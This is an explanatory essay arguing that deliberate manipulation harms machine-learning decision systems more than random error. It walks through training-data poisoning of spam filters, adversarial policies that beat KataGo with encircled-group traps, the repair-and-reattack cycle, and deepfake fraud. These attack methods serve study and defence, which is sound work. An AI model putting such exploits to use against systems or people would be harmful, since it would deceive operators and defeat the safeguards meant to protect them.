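# Why deliberate manipulation can do more harm than random error in machine-learning decision systems

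## Random error, manipulation and what an accuracy figure measures

Machine-learning decision systems are computer programs that learn from records of past cases and then decide, or largely decide, new ones, such as whether a payment goes through, whether an applicant is shortlisted for an interview, or whether a post stays online. The people who build and buy them usually judge them by how often they are right on a sample of ordinary cases. Since the mid-2000s, computer security researchers have objected that this figure only measures how a system performs when nobody is trying to fool it, while some people have good reason to study the system and provoke its mistakes.

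Suppose a bank's fraud filter scores every card payment and blocks those that look like theft. A woman on holiday buys a camera in a town she has never visited, and the filter blocks her card. A thief has worked out that the filter rarely stops small purchases at petrol stations, so he spreads a large theft over thirty small payments, all of which go through. The filter was wrong about both people, but only the thief caused the error deliberately.

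### What the accuracy figure averages over

To build such a filter, a developer starts with a training set of past payments. Each payment has features (amount, place, hour, type of shop) and a label recording whether it turned out to be fraudulent. A training procedure then searches a family of possible rules, $F$, for the one that does best on those records. Barreno, Nelson and colleagues (2006), in *Can Machine Learning Be Secure?*, one of the founding papers on attacks against learning systems, write the chosen rule as

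$$f^* = \arg\min_{f \in F} \sum_i \ell(f(x_i), y_i)$$

where $x_i$ is a payment's features, $y_i$ its true label, and $\ell$ the loss, a penalty that is zero when the rule gets the label right. The developer then runs the finished rule on other records, which played no part in the training, and counts the mistakes. The share of wrong decisions is the ordinary error rate, and accuracy is whatever remains.

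That number combines two kinds of mistake. A false positive is an innocent case that gets flagged, like the holidaymaker's camera, and a false negative is a guilty case that gets passed. Suppose 10,000 payments include 50 frauds. A filter that catches 30 of the frauds and also blocks 40 honest customers makes 60 mistakes, an error rate of 0.6%. A filter that blocks nothing makes only 50 mistakes, an error rate of 0.5%, so it has the better accuracy even though it catches no fraud.

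The average also weights each kind of payment by how often it appeared in the test records. A combination of features that never appeared there adds nothing to the error rate, however badly the filter would handle it. This does no harm as long as future payments resemble past ones, an assumption that Barreno and colleagues call stationarity. The error rate therefore measures how the filter performs on ordinary data, meaning inputs that people produce without regard to how the system decides. Real fraud records also include some payments that thieves designed to get past last year's filter, but these are at best a rough guide to what people will try against its successor.

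### Errors that nobody arranged

A random error is a wrong decision that nobody deliberately caused. Despite the name, random errors often follow a pattern. A fraud filter may block travellers far more often than people who stay at home, and a résumé screener may mark down everyone with a gap in their employment. These patterns can be unjust and expensive, and the same person may be affected by the same mistake for years. The errors still count as random because no one chose the input to cause them.

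Drift in the data also belongs with random error. When prices rise or a new payment app becomes popular, shoppers change their habits, the old records become a poorer guide, and mistakes multiply without anyone intending them. *The security of machine learning* (Barreno, Nelson and colleagues, 2010) treats this as the milder way for stationarity, the assumption that training data and new data come from the same distribution, to fail. The worse way is for an attacker who controls some of the data to break the assumption on purpose.

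### Manipulation, improvement and corrupted training data

Manipulation means changing an input to get a better decision without changing the underlying fact on which the operator wants to base the decision. It is possible because a system seldom observes that fact directly. The legal scholars Bambauer and Zarsky write in *The Algorithm Game* that algorithms estimate hard-to-measure qualities through proxies, and that the people being assessed adjust their behaviour in response.

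Not every adjustment is manipulation, though. Miller, Milli and Hardt (2019), in *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise*, draw the line in causal terms. Their subject is strategic classification, the theory of classifiers whose subjects change their features, at a cost, in response to the rule. Call the true quality $Y$ and the system's prediction $\hat{Y}$. Gaming moves $\hat{Y}$ and leaves $Y$ where it was; improvement moves both. For a rule $f$ applied to a whole population, they define the improvement it encourages as

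$$I(f) = \mathbb{E}[Y \text{ after people adapt to } f] - \mathbb{E}[Y]$$

and say that the rule encourages improvement when this is positive and gaming otherwise. Their running example is a software company whose screening model gives credit for contributions to open-source projects, so applicants contribute more. Did they become better engineers? If contributing teaches people to program, yes. If skilled people merely happen to contribute more, the extra contributions raise the score and nothing else. The data may show the same correlation either way.

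Whether a rule invites manipulation depends on what its subjects find easy as well as on what it measures, so the operator can't settle the matter by using only features that cause the quality in question. Miller and colleagues show this with a case in which a cause $X$ raises the quality $Y$, which in turn raises a symptom $Z$, and the classifier uses only $Z$. People can still improve, provided that changing $X$ and $Z$ together is easier than changing $Z$ alone. A coding test might work this way, since the score doesn't make anyone a better programmer, but for many people studying is the easiest way to raise it.

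Corrupting the training data is a different kind of attack from manipulation as defined above. Barreno and colleagues call attacks "causative" when they alter what the system learns and "exploratory" when they probe or exploit a system that has finished learning, as manipulation does. In a causative attack, a spammer might rearrange the words of a future sales pitch into a harmless message and send it while the filter is still learning, so that a filter that only counts words learns to accept the pitch. The amount of data an attacker needs varies widely. *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter*, by Nelson, Barreno and colleagues, showed that an attacker with access to only 1% of the training messages could make the SpamBayes filter useless. In the 2006 paper's deliberately simple model of an anomaly detector, an attacker must plant at least $N(e^{D}-1)$ points to move the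 region of accepted inputs by $D$ times its radius, where $N$ is the number of honest points. Moving it by one radius takes about 1.7 times as many planted points as there are honest ones.

### An indifferent world and an opponent who chooses

Engineers distinguished accidents from attacks long before anyone applied the distinction to machine learning. Safety engineers plan for accidental failures, such as worn parts and human mistakes. A program that only has to be reliable must withstand just these failures, which are the subject of Murphy's Law. Security engineers plan for an opponent. The security technologist Bruce Schneier, in his 2001 foreword to Ross Anderson's textbook *Security Engineering*, credits Anderson and Roger Needham with calling this work "programming Satan's computer".

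Schneier (2003) illustrated the difference between random error and manipulation with pairs of cases. In one, travellers forget knives in their hand luggage, and airport X-ray machines can spot them. An attacker instead picks a knife made of a material that shows up badly and positions it in the bag to make it even harder to see. The machine's success rate with forgotten knives may be a valid statistic, but it is a poor guide to the attacker's chances. The attacker can also deliberately repeat a trick that works. Schneier nevertheless thinks most defences protect against both accidents and attacks. A backup, for example, restores a lost file whether a clerk or a computer worm deleted it.

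*AI Safety vs. AI Security* (2025) applies much the same distinction to AI, separating unintentional failure from intentional attack. *AI Risk Management Should Incorporate Both Safety and Security* (2024) gives a practical reason to keep the two separate. Safety measures for large language models reduced accidental harm but were not robust enough against adversaries. An engineer who measured only accidental harm would have seen real progress and drawn the wrong conclusion about attacks.

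Manipulation and accident can be hard to tell apart in a running system, because they differ in how the input came about and the operator often has no record of that. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) observes that stop signs sometimes blow over in the wind, and that a vandal who wants to confuse a self-driving car can simply knock one down. The car's camera records the same scene in both cases. *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World* (Evtimov, Cui and colleagues, 2020), which examines deployed systems with millions of users, lists among the defender's basic problems that an odd input may be either an attack or something new but legitimate.

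### Hard cases

Suppose an applicant reads that an employer's screening program looks for SQL, a database language, and spends two months learning it purely to get past the program. This isn't manipulation, because her actual skills changed along with the program's input. *Incentive-Aware Machine Learning; Robustness, Fairness, Improvement & Causality* (2025), a survey of the field, treats a student who studies harder to clear an admission threshold the same way.

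Another applicant has a language model rewrite his résumé, improving the prose but keeping every statement true. Strictly, this is manipulation, since the input changed and his ability did not. The rewrite prevents a wrong decision if he is qualified and the clumsy original would have got him rejected, but it causes one if he is a muddled thinker and the employer was relying on clear prose as a sign of clear thinking. If most applicants use the same tool, the employer will soon learn very little about any of them from good prose. It seems best to accept that some manipulation is harmless, and to keep the term "motivated user" for someone who gains from a particular wrong decision and will work to get it.

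*Linear Strategic Classification with Endogenous Improvements* (2026) tries to account for such mixtures by dropping the older assumption that changing a feature never changes the true label. It assumes instead that people who change their features become as likely to be qualified as those who already had those features. Improvement is then a matter of degree, and the point at which manipulation begins depends on the classifier. This second assumption seems generous for the rewritten résumé, because it treats the applicant as no less likely to be qualified than people who wrote that well without help.

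An applicant who hides keywords where only the software will read them is clearly manipulating the system, but the term "manipulation" need not imply blame. Miller and colleagues acknowledge that "gaming" often expresses a moral judgement, usually from the standpoint of whoever runs the system, and cite work arguing that people can have a legitimate claim to some control over the rules used to classify them.

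A fraud filter's mistake can be a random error even when it lets a crime succeed. Suppose a pickpocket who has never heard of fraud filters buys a pair of trainers with a stolen card, and the payment goes through. The error is random because the filter played no part in his choice of purchase. The petrol-station thief, by contrast, shaped his payments around the filter. A thief who knows nothing about the filter and simply tries different purchases falls between the two. Gilmer and colleagues call the simplest version of this the "test set attack", in which the adversary alters nothing and hopes that the model gets an ordinary input wrong. The thief's first success is luck. When he repeats the purchase that worked, he is choosing it because of how the filter decides, and he now has an exploit, a repeatable way of making the system err.

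### The argument in four premises

The case against relying on average accuracy needs four claims:

1. A model with a low average error still errs somewhere.
2. People who gain from those errors can find them.
3. They can go on finding them as the operator changes the system.
4. Errors found this way cost more apiece than errors that happen by chance.

If all four hold, manipulation can do more harm than random error even in a system with an excellent ordinary error rate.

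Gilmer and colleagues argue that in many settings any test error above zero implies that there are inputs a sufficiently powerful attacker could use. They cite an experiment on synthetic data in which an adversary reliably found mistakes in a model that erred less than once in a hundred million ordinary cases. Nobody had shown such a close link for real images, and the argument depends heavily on how powerful the attacker is assumed to be. Ian Goodfellow, a co-author, disagrees in a passage of his own. He thinks the number of inputs a model gets wrong is mostly irrelevant to security, and that it matters more whether the errors are easy to find, repeatable, and common to many models.

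The evidence is mixed on how easily attackers can find inputs that cause errors. Users of "Not Hotdog", a phone app that reports whether a photograph shows a hot dog, fooled it repeatedly with no apparent expertise. Gilmer and colleagues tested a digit-recognition model that had withstood every attack of the type its designers had planned for. When they drew a line across each image at a random angle, it took a median of six tries to make the model err. But Evtimov and colleagues found that attackers on deployed systems seldom succeeded at the first attempt, even with full knowledge of the software and the model's parameters. Operators have some control over how many attempts an attacker gets.

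The claim about persistence rests on a record of adaptive attacks, which are designed or redesigned against a particular system or defence. By 2018 such attacks had shown 18 published defences to be weaker than their inventors had reported. Evtimov and colleagues describe the same cycle in practice, in which retraining often fixes one weakness and the adversaries move to another. They add that a defender only has to make an attack cost more than it brings in. So the third premise holds as long as somebody finds the effort worthwhile.

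The claim that a manipulated error does more harm than a random one rests on the attacker looking for profitable cases, while random errors fall on large and small cases alike. Barreno and colleagues, in the 2010 paper, assume for simplicity that the defender loses whatever the attacker gains. That is nearly true of stolen money, but a weak applicant who games his way onto a shortlist may waste only an hour of the employer's time on an interview. Of the four premises, the one about harm probably varies most from one use to another.

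So manipulation can do more harm than random error, but it does not always do so. Where attackers have little money to make, operators deploy statistical malware detectors even though they expect that a determined attacker could beat them. Goodfellow thinks it too optimistic to assume that an attacker is never present and too pessimistic to assume that one always is. In a comparison reproduced in the 2018 paper, a model hardened against one type of attack would make fewer mistakes overall than an undefended model only if attackers of that type were present at least 7.1% of the time.

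## What it means to be better than the average human

The first of the four premises is that a model with a low average error still makes mistakes on some inputs. Hardly anyone would deny this about a fraud filter or a résumé screener, but it is more contentious when the system is clearly better than people at its task. Someone who hears that a model makes fewer mistakes than the average human may infer that it is also harder for a cheat to fool than a human judge. The board game Go is a good test of that inference because programs beat the best players in the world and nobody disputes who won a game.

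KataGo, which the programmer David Wu published in 2019, was the strongest publicly available Go program when Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) set out to beat it. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, they explain that they chose it because they expected it to be unusually hard to exploit. A program that has learned to win at Go has already had to deal with opponents playing to beat it.

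### Go and KataGo in brief

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on the crossing points of a 19-by-19 grid, and a stone stays where it is unless the opponent captures it. Stones of one colour that touch along the lines form a group. The empty points next to a group are its liberties, and an opponent who fills the last of them captures the whole group and removes it from the board. A group that encloses two separate empty points, called eyes, is safe because the opponent can't fill both at once. Players may also pass, and two passes in a row end the game. Whoever holds more of the board wins.

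KataGo combines a neural network with a search. As Wu explains in Go Magic's *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*, the network takes a board position and produces a set of plausible moves and an estimate of each player's chance of winning. The search then tries promising moves, runs the network on the resulting positions, and corrects the first estimate. Researchers measure the search in "visits", roughly the number of future positions it examines before each move. The network plays better with the search than without it, so KataGo repeatedly plays itself using both and trains the network on the moves they produce. This gave KataGo an enormous amount of practice, nearly all of it against itself.

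### Training a program to beat one opponent

Wang and colleagues' attacking program could only place a stone or pass on its turn, like any other player. Its one large advantage was that it could run KataGo's network on any position, although it could not inspect the network's internal numbers. KataGo itself did not change throughout, as if it were a product that a company had already trained and released.

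The attacking program played against KataGo but learned only from its own moves, since the aim was to exploit KataGo, not imitate it. A normal Go program reads ahead as if its opponent will choose the moves it would choose itself. The attacking program instead used KataGo's own network to predict KataGo's replies, including its mistakes. It started from random settings and would have lost every game to the full KataGo, so the researchers first trained it against early, weak versions. Whenever it was winning often enough, they moved it to a later version or one that read further ahead.

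The attacker first learned to secure one corner and leave stones scattered through the areas that KataGo dominated. KataGo, playing without any search, then passed. The attacker passed too, which ended the game, and the scoring rules gave KataGo nothing for areas where enemy stones still stood. In 247 of 250 sampled games, KataGo passed and lost while estimating its chance of winning at above 99.5%. The attack took 0.13% of the computing used to train KataGo. Wang and colleagues say they had switched off KataGo's human-style options and used rules on which it had trained. They were answering people who suspected that KataGo was only following human etiquette, since human players would agree to remove the scattered stones before counting.

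The researchers then forbade KataGo to pass while a pass could still affect the result, and the attacker lost all 1,000 games. The patch created a smaller weakness, because in some positions whoever moves next loses stones, and a program that may not pass has to move. An attacker trained against the patched KataGo learned a different and much stronger attack.

### The encircled group

The attacker builds a small group that looks doomed, and KataGo surrounds it with stones that join into a ring. Over many moves, the attacker encircles the ring, cutting it off from KataGo's other stones, and captures the whole ring by filling its liberties.

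The team's Go expert annotated one such game. KataGo's estimated chance of winning passed 90% before move 10, and the expert thought a strong human would also have had a large advantage by then, because the attacker opened badly. The attacker began the small group at move 20 and the outer encirclement at move 74. For more than a hundred moves after that, KataGo could have saved its ring with simple moves that a player with a few months' experience might find. Move 189 made the loss certain. In games like this, KataGo's estimate typically stayed above 99% for most of the game and often collapsed only one move before the capture.

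The attacker won 97.3% of 1,000 games against KataGo at 4,096 visits a move, a setting that Wang and colleagues rate far above the best human players. With more search, KataGo lost less often but still lost most games. The attacker won 82% of 50 games at a million visits and 72% of 50 at ten million, when a single move can take over an hour on a powerful home computer. The researchers also gave KataGo a billion visits on each of five positions where, playing at a million visits, it had missed its last chance to win, and it still chose a losing move in all five.

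They estimate that training the attacker took about 14% of the computation used to train KataGo. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024), a follow-up by an overlapping team, gives the figure as 10%.

The attacking program was bad at Go. It beats KataGo, which beats professionals, but it loses to amateurs. One of the researchers, a novice, beat it comfortably playing either colour. The team also put it on KGS, a public Go server, where it played more than 2,300 games in a month and ranked around 17 kyu, a beginner's grade.

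### Why the average hid the weakness

Wu has offered an explanation in which he was more than 70% confident. KataGo's network was convolutional, so each layer mostly passes information between neighbouring points on the board. A natural way for such a network to count a group's liberties is to pass running totals from stone to stone. This gives the right total when the group branches like a tree, but in a large ring the totals can keep going round, so that the same liberties are counted two or three times and the ring appears much safer than it is. Wu found that breaking the ring usually removed the error, even when the stones inside remained surrounded.

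He also estimated that large, vulnerable rings arise naturally in fewer than one game in a thousand. In professional play, a notable case comes up every few years. If KataGo lost every game in which such a ring arose naturally, its ordinary losing rate would rise by at most a tenth of a percentage point. Training would therefore do little to teach the network a better method, and an observer comparing win rates would notice almost nothing. The attacker, however, produces a ring or something very close to one in nearly every game.

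In Scientific American's *Can AI Be Superhuman?* (2024), Wu calls strong Go programs "superhuman on average" but not "superhuman in the worst cases". Adam Gleave, who helped lead both studies, told the magazine that his team had started using the phrase "typically superhuman".

Tseng and colleagues turn the distinction into a test in which an all-knowing observer can hand any of a system's decisions to a person of ordinary skill. The system is "human-robust" if there is no point at which that person, without hindsight, would consistently and deliberately do substantially better. KataGo failed because almost any amateur could have taken over before move 189 and saved the ring. A system can beat the average human on average and still fail this test, because the cases in which the person would do better count for so little in the average.

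Greater skill did remove the simplest exploits. Wang and colleagues also tested KataGo against crude scripted opponents. A version from about a quarter of the way through its training, playing without search, lost every game to a script that placed stones at random. The finished version did much better. The most successful script, which played around the edge of the board, won 45% of its games as White when KataGo used no search, and none of the scripts worked well once KataGo examined even four positions a move. So it's reasonable to expect a better system to be harder to fool by accident or with a simple trick, but not to expect it to withstand an opponent who works hard to find a weakness.

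### Repairs, and attacks on the repairs

In December 2022 KataGo's developers began starting 0.08% of its practice games from positions with a ring under attack. By May 2023 the original attacker won 0 of 50 games against the new version, even when KataGo used only 32 visits a move. The weakness remained, however. Wang and colleagues trained the attacker further, with about half as much computing again, and it used a slightly different ring to win 47% of 400 games against KataGo at 4,096 visits a move. It won 17.5% of 40 games when KataGo used 100,000 visits.

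Tseng and colleagues then tested three defences, beginning with KataGo's own retraining, which had gone on for a year by December 2023. A new attacker beat that version 91% of the time at 512 visits, without using a ring. It steered KataGo into giving away two stones for nothing. KataGo then needed to recapture but couldn't, because the rules forbid a move that repeats an earlier position. A group that the attacker had seemed to lose came back to life.

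Their next defence was to train KataGo and an attacker in turn for nine rounds. In each round, they trained KataGo against the latest attacker until KataGo's results stopped improving, then trained the attacker against the improved KataGo. The final KataGo beat all the attackers it had trained against, but a new attacker that had never played the intermediate versions still won 81% of its games against it at 512 visits.

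The last defence tested Wu's explanation by replacing the convolutional network with a vision transformer, a design that can relate distant points on the board directly. The resulting program reached roughly top human level at 32,768 visits and won two of three games against professionals. It still lost 78% of its games against an attacker that used rings.

| Target | Visits a move | Attacker's training as a share of the target's | Attacker's wins |
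|---|---|---|---|
| Original KataGo | 4,096 | 10% | 97% |
| Retrained on rings, May 2023 | 4,096 | 13% | 47% |
| Retrained on rings, December 2023, giveaway trick | 512 | 6% | 91% |
| Retrained on rings, December 2023, new ring | 65,536 | 13% | 27% |
| Retrained on rings, May 2024 | 4,096 | 9% | 75% |
| Retrained on rings, May 2024 | 65,536 | 9% | 56% |
| After the arms race, fresh attacker | 512 | 5% | 81% |
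| After the arms race, arms-race attacker | 65,536 | 26% | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 467% | 78% |

The three headline figures make the defences look a little worse than they were. The fresh attacker that won 81% of its games against the arms-race version won only 4% when that version searched 4,096 positions a move. The attacker that beat the vision transformer was a further-trained copy of the original ring attacker, and its whole training took more than four times as much computing as the transformer program's, though the extra training alone took less. However, the arms-race version had become weaker at ordinary Go, and the original, undefended KataGo beat it in 66% of games.

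Tseng and colleagues found that defending against any one fixed attack takes little computing. In their arms race, finding the attacks took 18 times as much computing as learning to resist them. If somebody found a much faster way to generate new attacks, a developer might be able to train on enough of them to end the attackers' advantage in Go. That is a serious possibility and the best reason to doubt that the advantage is permanent.

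Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024) made another attempt in *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*. They alternated convolutional layers with transformer layers, and their network played better than a purely convolutional one and judged rings more accurately. On 24 games that Wang's team had published, the original attack's success rate fell from 70.44% to 23.91%. However, they tested the network only against the existing attacker, a kind of test on which KataGo's first repair got a perfect score, and did not train a new attacker against it.

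Wu told Go Magic that KataGo now correctly evaluates the vast majority of the positions it used to get wrong. He still considers the underlying problem unsolved, because there are too many combinations of ring sizes, liberties and neighbouring groups to cover by adding examples.

### Is Go a special case?

A sceptic could accept all of this and still doubt that it has much to do with banks or employers. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that Go programs may be unusually vulnerable. KataGo trained almost entirely against itself, whereas a fraud filter trains on the records of real thieves. A Go game also gives the attacker a hundred quiet moves to set a trap, an opportunity that a single payment doesn't offer.

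Tseng and colleagues argue that it should be easy to make a Go program hard to exploit, because the programs are far better than people, an attacker has only a limited set of legal moves, and training a program to win doesn't conflict with training it to resist exploitation. These considerations have conflicting implications, so the KataGo results can't be used to estimate a failure rate for fraud filters. But the results do refute the general claim that a system with enough average skill will also resist exploitation.

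A stronger objection is that the attacking program could consult KataGo's network as often as it liked, which very few fraudsters can do with a bank's filter. In an online discussion in which Wu took part, one participant imagined someone who queries a simulation of the chess champion Magnus Carlsen millions of times, uses what the search found to beat the real Carlsen, and asked whether that person would really have beaten him. Another participant replied that players prepare with computers anyway, and that the winner still has to apply an idea at the board in positions he hasn't seen. He also doubted that Carlsen has any flaw that a generally weak player could exploit, as the attacking program exploits KataGo's.

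How much the access matters depends on whether a trick found on one system works on others. The program itself transferred badly, winning 8 of 132 games (6.1%) against Leela Zero and 5 of 142 (3.5%) against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman programs, without further training. Even these few wins are remarkable for a player of beginner's strength, since the best humans almost never beat either program. The attacker was also at a disadvantage because it kept predicting KataGo's replies while playing a different opponent.

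People used the trick against other programs far more successfully. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert and one of the researchers, studied the attacker's games and then played without computer help. On KGS, Pelrine won 14 of 15 games against the strongest bot available, a customised KataGo unconnected with the team. Pelrine won even after giving it nine free stones at the start, a lead that would let a human professional beat practically anyone. The same method worked against KataGo and Leela Zero at 100,000 visits. Other players have since used rings to beat several more programs, including FineArt, whose code is not public.

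Some exploits are harder to pass on to humans. The researchers' website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, describes the giveaway trick as difficult for humans to learn, though it includes a game in which Pelrine reproduces the trick against a KataGo running with almost no search.

The objection about access is partly right. Somebody needed free use of a copy of one program to find the ring. Without it, the ring might have stayed hidden, as it apparently had since 2019 despite constant use by enthusiasts and professionals. But once the idea was known, other people could use it against programs that neither they nor the researchers had been able to probe. A private fraud filter with no related public model is better protected than FineArt was, particularly if its operator limits the number of attempts. An employer who builds a screener on a widely available model is closer to FineArt's position.

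### Are human judges any harder to fool?

The choice between a program and a person depends on how exploitable the person is, and nobody can measure that the way Wang and colleagues measured it for KataGo. To train an attacker against a loan officer, a researcher would need an unchanging copy of the officer that could answer millions of questions and forget each one. Precise, repeatable exploits against people may seem rare partly because nobody can search for them this way.

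In the closest experiments, researchers tune an attack on machines and then try it on people. In *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (2018), Gamaleldin Elsayed and colleagues altered photographs so that image-recognition networks would misclassify them, then showed them to volunteers for less than a tenth of a second. The alterations made the volunteers more likely to answer wrongly too.

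In *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (2023), Vijay Veerabadran and colleagues tested people without time pressure. They showed people pairs of altered pictures and asked, for example, which one looked more like a cat, although neither showed a cat. People chose the picture that had been altered towards "cat" more often than chance, even when the changes were very faint. The alterations shifted people's answers only modestly overall, whereas the same kind of alteration can make a machine give a confident wrong answer nearly every time. These results suggest that people share some of this weakness, but to a much smaller degree.

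Criminals can fool people more effectively through social engineering than through faint changes to pictures. Social engineering means deceiving someone into handing over money or access, often by posing as a person they trust or obey. In early 2024 an employee in the Hong Kong office of Arup, a British engineering firm, received a message about a secret transaction that appeared to come from the firm's chief financial officer. The employee suspected fraud, but then joined a video call with people who looked and sounded like the finance chief and other colleagues. They were deepfakes, which are convincing imitations made with software. The employee made 15 transfers worth about HK$200 million (roughly US$25 million) and discovered the fraud only after checking with head office. Hong Kong police described the case that February, and Arup confirmed in May that it was the victim.

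The video call gave the employee the reassurance that a careful person would want. The case shows that an opponent who anticipates a person's suspicion can overcome it, though we can't tell from one case how often such calls succeed.

In a study published in January 2026, University of Florida researchers compared thousands of people with deepfake detection programs. According to the university's *Machines spot deepfake pictures better than humans*, the programs were up to 97% accurate on still pictures of faces, while people did no better than chance. The programs did no better than chance on videos, which people judged correctly about two-thirds of the time. People in a good mood did worse on the videos, which the university suggests may be because they were more trusting.

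Neither the volunteers nor the programs did better overall, and both figures probably overstate how well either would detect fraud. The volunteers knew they were judging whether a face was real, while the Arup employee was trying to do a job. The university also doesn't mention any attempt to tune the fakes against the volunteers or the programs. A forger who could test each video on a detector first would presumably use only the ones that passed.

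### An office of people and a server full of copies

A single person, then, is not obviously a safer judge than a single program. The differences between people and programs are larger when an attacker faces many judges, or the same judge many times.

People vary in what fools them. Suppose a fraudster's story convinces 5% of clerks, independently of one another. If he tries it on 20 clerks, his chance of finding at least one believer is

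$$1 - 0.95^{20} \approx 0.64$$

So variety among employees does little to protect a firm that a single mistake would ruin, because a fraudster can look for the most trusting employee as well as the most convincing story. Variety helps a great deal when the fraudster wants to repeat the fraud. Over 1,000 attempts, the story works about 50 times, while an exploit as reliable as the ring was against the original KataGo works about 970 times. Every institution that runs a copy of the same model is vulnerable to that exploit. Buying from different suppliers may not restore the variety, since Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo and FineArt came from different developers and all had trouble with rings.

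Unlike a human player, the KGS bot did not learn from its defeats, and it lost 14 of 15 games to the same idea. Wu told Go Magic that a person can often grasp the key concept after a few examples, whereas a network seems to need a great many. Tseng and colleagues suggest that operators can partly compensate by updating the system while an attacker is still trying to learn an exploit.

An attacker can also exploit human memory. Fan, Zhang and Yuan (2025) argue in *Position* that people who rely on a program adjust their trust according to its recent performance. After it has been right several times in a row, they check it less, so an attacker who waits until then can get a large error past them. If he attacks too often, they notice the mistakes and stop relying on the program. In their simulations, well-timed attacks had more effect than frequent ones. Those results come from modelled people,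 and there is little other work to compare them with. Fan and colleagues surveyed 9,275 papers on adversarial examples and found only nine that dealt meaningfully with human factors.

A clerk who has doubts can ask a colleague, which is probably the most useful protection people have. The Arup fraudsters defeated it by impersonating the colleagues. It works only if the clerk reaches the colleague through a channel the attacker doesn't control, such as a call to a number already on file. Similarly, operators often have programs pass uncertain cases to a person, so that a program's mistake doesn't settle the matter. That rule would not have helped KataGo, whose estimated chance of winning was above 99% for most of the games it went on to lose. The person reviewing a case also needs time to check it properly. Fan and colleagues cite research in which people under tight deadlines tended to simply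 follow the program.

Finally, KataGo was a fixed policy that anyone could copy, so an attacker could practise against it in private for as long as they liked, then use the resulting attack on any other copy. Practising on people takes time, may alarm them, and teaches the attacker only so much about the next person. But an employer can lose this advantage by making all its staff follow the same rule. If every clerk in a call centre must reset the password of any caller who knows a customer's date of birth and postcode, a thief who learns the rule once can use it on any of them.

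## Error rates on ordinary data and under attack

Vulnerable rings of stones rarely arise in KataGo's ordinary games, but it lost nearly every game to an opponent that built them deliberately. Any decision system likewise has one error rate on ordinary inputs and another on inputs that someone chose to make it fail. A short proof shows that giving users a choice of inputs can't lower the worst-case error rate. How much that rate rises depends on what users can change, how many attempts they get and how much they learn from each.

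### Two definitions of risk

Let $x$ be the features of a case, $y$ the correct decision and $f(x)$ the system's decision. The ordinary risk is the probability that the system gets a case wrong:

$$R(f) = P(f(x) \neq y)$$

The error rate on ordinary test records estimates $R(f)$. According to *SoK*, a survey of machine-learning security (Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues, 2016), learning theory guarantees that, given enough training examples, the trained rule will very probably have almost as low a risk as the best rule in the family that the developer searched. But this guarantee depends on stationarity and covers only average performance. A rule could even reach 100% accuracy on ordinary data while misclassifying many inputs that have no chance of arising naturally, and an attacker can supply those inputs.

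To describe an attack, let $A(x)$ be the set of inputs that a user who starts with $x$ could submit instead, without changing the fact that the decision is meant to track. If $x$ is one large purchase with a stolen card, $A(x)$ might include the same theft split into small payments, or moved to another shop or another hour. The risk under attack is

$$R_A(f) = \mathbb{E}\left[\max_{x' \in A(x)} \mathbf{1}\{f(x') \neq y\}\right]$$

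The symbol $\mathbf{1}\{\cdot\}$ equals 1 when the decision is wrong and 0 when it is right. The maximum is therefore 1 if even one of the available inputs leads to a wrong decision. The label $y$ stays fixed because arranging a theft differently does not make it legitimate.

Now suppose that leaving the input alone is one of the user's options, so that $x$ belongs to $A(x)$. The largest value over a set can't be smaller than the value at one of its members, so for every case

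$$\max_{x' \in A(x)} \mathbf{1}\{f(x') \neq y\} \;\geq\; \mathbf{1}\{f(x) \neq y\}$$

Averaging both sides over all cases gives $R_A(f) \geq R(f)$. The two are equal when users can change nothing, and giving users more options never lowers $R_A$. The inequality can fail if users cannot submit the original input. For example, if a website compresses every photograph before its filter sees it, some of the mistakes the filter would have made on the originals may disappear.

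This definition assumes that everyone is trying to cause a mistake, including honest customers, who do not want their own payments blocked. The earlier filter faces 10,000 payments, catches 30 of the 50 frauds and blocks 40 honest customers. If every thief finds a way past it, its mistakes rise from 60 to 90 and its overall error rate rises from 0.6% to 0.9%, but the share of frauds that get through rises from 40% to 100%. The error rate under attack is therefore much more informative when it is calculated from the attackers' inputs alone.

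### What happens when attackers are a small share of the traffic

An operator who keeps a single running error rate for everything the system handles may never notice an attack. Suppose manipulated inputs make up 1% of the traffic and the system gets 60% of them wrong, while it gets 2% of everything else wrong. The overall error rate is

$$0.01 \times 0.60 + 0.99 \times 0.02 = 0.0258$$

or 2.58%. That is close enough to 2% to look like a slightly bad month. Yet the manipulated 1% of inputs accounts for nearly a quarter of all the mistakes.

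The overall error rate can improve even as a system becomes easier to attack. Suppose 1% of inputs are manipulated, and an update cuts the error rate on ordinary inputs from 2% to 1.5% but raises it on manipulated inputs from 60% to 100%. The overall rate falls from 2.58% to 2.49%, so a team that judges updates by that number would release this one. The overall rate can also change when the system hasn't. If more people learn how to fool the original system and manipulated inputs grow to 10% of the traffic, its overall error rate rises from 2.58% to 7.8%.

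Separating manipulated inputs from innocent ones solves the arithmetic problem, but operators often can't tell which are which. They therefore can't rely only on their traffic records, and have to commission attacks in which they know the right answer.

### Why a rare error can be close at hand

Even when errors are rare, the geometry of systems with many features often lets a user cause one without changing an input drastically.

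Picture each input as a point in a space with one dimension for each feature. The decision boundary is the surface that separates the inputs the system would approve from those it would reject. Suppose the boundary near some correctly handled input is flat, and that chance adds Gaussian noise (variation that follows the bell curve) to every feature independently, with a standard deviation of 1. The noise causes an error only if it carries the point across the boundary. Movement parallel to the boundary makes no difference, so only the part of the noise that points straight at it matters. That part also follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, however many features there are. If $d$ is the distance to the boundary and $\Phi$ is the cumulative bell curve, the error rate in noise is

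$$\mu = \Phi(-d), \qquad \text{so} \qquad d = -\Phi^{-1}(\mu)$$

An error rate of one in a million puts the boundary 4.75 standard deviations away.

With 10,000 features, the squared length of the noise is the sum of 10,000 terms that average 1, so its length is typically close to $\sqrt{10{,}000} = 100$. This is about 21 times the length of the shortest step that causes an error. The noise still causes an error only once in a million times, because nearly all of its length runs parallel to the boundary. Somebody who knows the right direction can cause one with a change less than 5% as large.

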